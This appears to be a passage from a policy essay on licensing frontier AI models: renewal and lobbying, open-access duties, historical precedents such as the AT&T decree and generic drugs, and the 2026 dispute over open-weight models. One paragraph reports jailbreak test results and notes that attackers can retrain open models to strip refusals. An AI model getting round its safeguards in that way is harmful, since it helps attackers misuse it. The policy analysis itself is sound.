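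Defaults matter for individual approvals too. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal for mandatory testing by CAISI that would let a developer release its model if CAISI misses a deadline. This protects small developers from endless delay, but if CAISI is understaffed, models could be released before testing is finished. For the most dangerous capabilities, a short extension with written reasons seems safer than automatic release.

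The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. If the whole Act expired, developers would lose that protection, and officials could return to export controls. Congress might do better to let the emergency power expire but keep the ban on using other laws for the same purpose.

The law could also specify the evidence needed for renewal. It could require an office outside the licensing agency to publish, before the vote, how long new and established applicants waited, what each spent, how many withdrew, and which dangers the tests had found. Good evidence would not guarantee a good decision, as Hawaii's auditor discovered, but legislators would find it harder to renew the licensing requirement without discussing its drawbacks.

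### Lobbying at each renewal

Every renewal also gives incumbents a chance to seek changes to the law, such as adding a test they already pass or removing one they find expensive. OpenAI and Anthropic both changed their positions on regulation between 2023 and 2026, so nobody can be sure which they would do. A licensing law that never came up for renewal would give them fewer such chances, though they could still lobby the agency and ask Congress for amendments.

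Newcomers would be at a disadvantage in these debates. Start-ups that gave up because of the licence would have no lobbyists, and those still waiting for approval might not want to criticise the agency. The reviewers would have to interview applicants who withdrew and investors who decided not to fund a developer. They could also compare the number of new developers just below the licensing threshold with the number just above it. A sharp drop at the threshold would suggest that the licence was keeping companies out, although the cost of larger training runs could explain part of it.

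## Open-access provisions

Supporters of open-access provisions want to help outsiders from the day a licence takes effect, whereas a sunset clause does nothing for newcomers until its date arrives. Some supporters would give outsiders access to licensed models, their weights or the computing power behind them, and others would exempt open models from licensing. These rules would help different people, and few would help a company build its own frontier model.

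| Provision | Who gains | Which barrier it lowers | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption for open-weight models | Open developers and businesses that build on their models | The cost and wait of approval, and the exclusion of published weights | The cost of training |
| Duty to sell access on equal terms | Businesses that build products on a leader's model | Favouritism towards the leader's own products and partners | The leader's control of the model |
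| Access for researchers and testers | Universities, auditors and officials | The agency's dependence on companies for information | Competition for customers |
| Public computing power | Start-ups and universities | The cost of training | The licence itself |
| Shorter approval for a proven design | Developers that follow the leaders | The cost and wait of approval | The long review for an unfamiliar design |
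| Access for states that accept the rules | Latecomer states | Exclusion from the use of frontier AI | Dependence on a foreign supplier |

### Selling access on equal terms

A licensed developer can sell access to its model and also compete with the businesses that buy it, for example by offering its own coding assistant. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) propose addressing this through the law of networks, platforms and utilities. These rules require an owner to serve all customers on the same terms, and officials may also control its prices or bar it from competing with its customers. Narechania and Sitaraman expect rules set in advance to work better than antitrust cases brought after the harm.

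Charging every customer the same price may not be enough to protect those that compete with the developer. Suppose a model costs its developer $4 a month per user to run, and the developer charges every maker of coding assistants $10, including its own assistant business. Each maker has another $5 of costs, and the developer sells its assistant for $14. An independent maker that matches that price loses $1 per user. The developer's assistant business also loses $1 on paper, but the company as a whole makes $5. To prevent this, officials would have to regulate the $10 price or separate the two businesses.

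A duty to treat customers alike can also conflict with safety. For example, Anthropic restricted Mythos 5 to defensive partners, which let them fix software before attackers had a similar tool. A law could allow such early access if the criteria for choosing partners were published.

Even access on perfect terms doesn't make a customer a competitor, because the leader can still set the limits of the service and keeps the weights. Howard argues that people with the full model can build its successor faster, partly because they can retrain it and study its internal workings. Distillation is the main way for a customer to turn access into a rival model, and the leading developers forbid it in their terms of service. A rule that allowed some distillation would therefore do more for competition than a rule about prices, but it would also help foreign developers that the US government wants to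 hold back.

### What happened when AT&T had to share its patents

In 1949 the US government sued AT&T for shutting other companies out of the market for telephone equipment. AT&T's companies, known as the Bell System, ran most of the country's telephones and bought most of their equipment from a subsidiary, Western Electric. The 1956 settlement left that arrangement in place, but it required Bell to license all its existing patents free of charge and barred it from most businesses other than telecommunications.

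*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) compared inventions that built on Bell's patents with those that built on closely matched patents from other owners. The decree led to a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications. Their 2017 working paper put the overall increase in follow-on innovation at 17%, mainly from young and small companies.

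Other makers of telephone equipment could use the patents too, but Bell, their largest potential customer, still bought from its own subsidiary. Access to technology seems to have helped most where its owner didn't also control the customers. This suggests that access to a leader's AI model would help a start-up that uses it to design factory parts more than one that wants to sell a rival chatbot. The precedent is less reassuring if AI leaders enter most of their customers' markets, since the decree barred Bell from doing that.

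Inventors who learned from a Bell patent could keep and improve what they learned, whereas a customer of an AI service loses the model when the supplier cuts off access. The decree is therefore closer to compulsory publication of weights than to a duty to sell access. The evidence from the decree covers inventions but not prices or market shares, and the 17% increase in follow-on work is a useful gain that does not amount to a new industry.

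### Researchers and public computing

Independent researchers can tell a licensing agency things that the companies might not. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on technology, said that losing access to Chinese open models would be a "big problem for doing research", according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). He values them because researchers can modify and study them more freely than closed models. A law could require licence holders to give approved researchers similar access, perhaps on the company's own computers so that the weights stay there. This would make the agency less dependent on the companies' account of their models, but it would not give the companies more competition.

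Public computing power reduces a newcomer's largest cost. In the earlier example, the small developer lost $40 million after paying for approval and waiting six months. If the government gave it $100 million worth of computing, half of its training cost, it would make $60 million instead, even though the licence would cost as much and take as long. The same gift would cover only 5% of the large developer's $2 billion training run, so public computing on this scale could keep a challenger in business without bringing it to the frontier.

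Narechania and Sitaraman point out that Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate cloud computing. Google is itself a frontier developer, and the other two have invested in Anthropic and OpenAI. A government that rented computing from them to help challengers would therefore be paying the leading developers and their investors. A publicly owned data centre, one form of what Narechania and Sitaraman call a public option, would avoid this but take years to build.

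### Copying an approved drug

The 1962 drug law made generic drugs, which are cheaper copies of existing ones, expensive to bring to market because their makers usually had to repeat clinical trials that the original company had already done. The Drug Price Competition and Patent Term Restoration Act of 1984 removed this requirement. A generic company now has to show that its product contains the same active ingredient and that the body absorbs it in the same way. In return, Congress gave the original makers longer patents and a period in which the Food and Drug Administration would not approve copies.

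Generics made up 19% of American prescriptions in 1984, 43% in 1996 and about 90% in recent years. The Act was not the only cause, since insurers and state laws also encouraged pharmacists to substitute generics. But before it passed, only about a third of best-selling drugs with expired patents had a generic version, and by the late 1990s nearly all did. A licensing system can evidently leave a lot of room for competition if later applicants can rely on the first applicant's tests.

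The original makers soon found ways to delay generic copies. If a generic company challenged a patent and the original maker sued within 45 days, the FDA generally had to delay approval for up to 30 months, however weak the patent was. Some companies then listed more patents to get further delays. The maker of the antidepressant Paxil got five overlapping delays, which together lasted more than five years. In 2003, Congress limited companies to one delay.

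Other companies paid their challengers to wait. In 2010 the Federal Trade Commission estimated that settlements with such payments kept generics off the market almost 17 months longer than settlements without them and cost patients and insurers $3.5 billion a year. The Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that these payments can break antitrust law. Some original makers also refused to sell the samples that generic companies needed for comparison, and in 2019 Congress gave the generic companies a right to sue for them.

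An AI agency could offer a similar shortcut to a developer that used an approved training method and approved safeguards. The comparison with drugs is loose because pills with the same ingredient have the same effect, whereas models trained in much the same way can behave differently. A company must also disclose an invention to patent it, but the leading AI developers keep their methods secret. The shortcut would work best for a start-up that makes modest changes to an approved open-weight model, since officials could test only the changes.

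The shortcut would still favour the leaders' methods, because theirs would probably be the first approved designs. The drug companies' record also suggests that a licence holder's complaint should not automatically pause someone else's application, and that followers should have a right to test the approved model they have to match.

### The dispute of July and August 2026

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. Officials in Washington considered restrictions on Chinese open models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said such models should meet the same standards as American ones. Axios noted that the United States had no detailed safety standards at the time.

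On 22 July, more than 200 start-ups warned the administration in a letter that restricting access to foreign models could weaken their businesses and create a monopoly among the AI giants, according to The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*. Two days later, 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, signed a broader letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which had more than 270 signatories by 3 August.

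The signatories argued that open models let a business avoid dependence on one supplier and create competition among cloud companies and chip makers as well as among developers. They admitted that nobody can take back released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they wrote that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need equally capable models. They also warned that reliance on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

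Amodei replied on 27 July in a statement on Anthropic's website. He denied that Anthropic had ever sought a ban on open-weight models, and called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wrote that banning American businesses from using them would protect AI companies from competition but would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. He wanted mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release.

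He also rejected the claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main example was biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defending against it would take years. The letter's example was cybersecurity. Both arguments could be right about their own examples, because a software company can release a fix in hours, while vaccinating a country takes much longer. An exemption could therefore require tests of open models for biological dangers but not for ordinary hacking skills.

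Sacks had said that this sort of scrutiny could amount to regulatory capture, and companies selling closed models would indeed benefit from it. But those companies responded differently to the letter. OpenAI and Google were not among the first signatories (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*) but signed later, while Anthropic did not sign. Supporters of open models had commercial interests too. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and Microsoft and Amazon can rent out computers for models they did not pay to train.

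On 4 August the White House told companies that its voluntary testing would not cover open-weight models, even Chinese ones, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026) says the exclusion applies "at least for now". So the first standing American arrangement for reviewing frontier models burdened the leading closed-model companies but not their cheaper competitors. According to Fortune (2026), Sacks predicted later that month that an approval agency would create long queues of models, and said that China would not adopt the same constraints.

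By November, US officials were considering whether to require American companies to disclose their use of Chinese models, but they had not restricted that use, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

### What an exemption does to a licence

If open-weight models are exempt, a developer whose closed model fails its licensing test can publish the weights instead. Few companies would give away a model they hoped to sell, but a company that earns its money from chips or advertising might, as might one whose government wanted influence abroad. The public would then have the dangerous model without the monitoring that a closed service allows.

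Exempting open models also limits how much time a licence can gain. The UK's AI Security Institute finds that the best Chinese open models are four to seven months behind the closed frontier on cyber tasks, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. A licence that exempted these models could keep a new hacking ability from the public for about that long. Half a year might be enough time to repair the most important software, but it would be too short to prepare for an engineered virus.

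Without an exemption, open developers would find it harder than closed ones to pay for approval. Anyone can run an open model and sell the service, and the Manhattan Institute observes that this competition pushes the price towards the cost of computing. That is good for customers but leaves the developer little revenue to cover a $50 million approval cost. A government could pay for the tests itself to avoid driving open models out.

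Amodei's distinction between a ban and mandatory testing also weakens for foreign models. American officials cannot make Moonshot submit a model for testing. They could only forbid American businesses and websites to use or host it, and he says such a ban would not stop attackers. He accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, and thinks China might agree to it because biological weapons threaten China too. Until China agrees, a testing rule would remove the leading companies' cheapest competitors from the lawful market, while criminals could still get the weights.

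The evidence on safeguards doesn't settle whether openness itself is the problem. In a 2025 government evaluation that the Manhattan Institute describes, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used common tricks, compared with 8% for the American models in the comparison. Yet OpenAI's open-weight model resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model. These tests are weak evidence of what a determined attacker could do, because an attacker can retrain an open model to remove its refusals. Officials would learn more by trying to remove a model's safeguards and then measuring what it could do.

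This suggests a narrower exemption than open developers want. Models below a capability threshold would be exempt, as in the industry proposals that Amodei praised for not covering start-ups and universities. A stronger open model would have to show that it was safe even after someone retrained it to do harm. Most open models would be exempt from this requirement, which would apply only to the few that compete most directly with the leaders.

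The Manhattan Institute instead proposes that leading companies seeking antitrust protection to cooperate on security be required to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. This would partly answer the charge that such cooperation is a cartel, and it would give start-ups an American alternative to Chinese models. But a company could avoid the requirement by not claiming the protection, and one that did claim it would have reason to release models just weak enough not to hurt its own sales. The institute itself says that only a narrow range of models is both strong enough to compete and safe enough to publish.

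### Access between states

Leading states could offer latecomers access to AI in return for accepting an international licence. In a 2025 report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Claire Dennis and her co-authors divide what states might share into the resources for developing AI, use of the finished systems, and the money those systems earn. Leading states are least willing to share the resources, which do the most to help a latecomer develop its own models. Sharing only the money would leave the technology with the leading states.

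Ho and colleagues suggest that access to advanced AI could persuade states to join a system of rules. Their Frontier AI Collaborative would resemble Gavi, a partnership of governments, companies and charities that supplies vaccines to poor countries. They doubt how much the Collaborative could achieve alone, because many countries also lack the computers, internet service and trained people to use advanced AI. A UN advisory body proposed a global fund to meet these needs in 2024, and in February 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, set a target of $3 billion.

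Article IV of the nuclear treaty and the US controls of June 2026 give latecomers reason to doubt these offers, although the Multilateral Fund for ozone did pay. Ho and colleagues mention one protection against a supplier cutting off access, the reserve of reactor fuel that the International Atomic Energy Agency keeps in Kazakhstan. A country can buy from it if its usual supplier fails to deliver. States could store copies of a model's weights in the same way, in data centres that the supplier did not control. But unlike uranium, which keeps for decades, a stored model would soon be obsolete, so the latecomer would still need the supplier's next one.

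Published weights are the most credible form of access, and also the most dangerous, because no government can take them back. Chinese companies already offer them without asking other states to accept any rules, and the Manhattan Institute reports that Chinese models made up 41% of open-weight downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, against 36.5% for American ones. A latecomer that can download a good model for free has less reason to give up its own ambitions in exchange for access to a slightly better one. But Chinese developers could stop publishing new models, and some American officials fear that Beijing wants to make foreign businesses dependent on Chinese models before that happens.

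A latecomer could ask that its promise not to train frontier models lapse if the access stops, much as the ozone treaty made poorer countries' duties depend partly on receiving payment. This provision would be worth more to India than to a country with no AI industry. But if access stopped after ten years, even India might have lost its best engineers and be unable to train frontier models.
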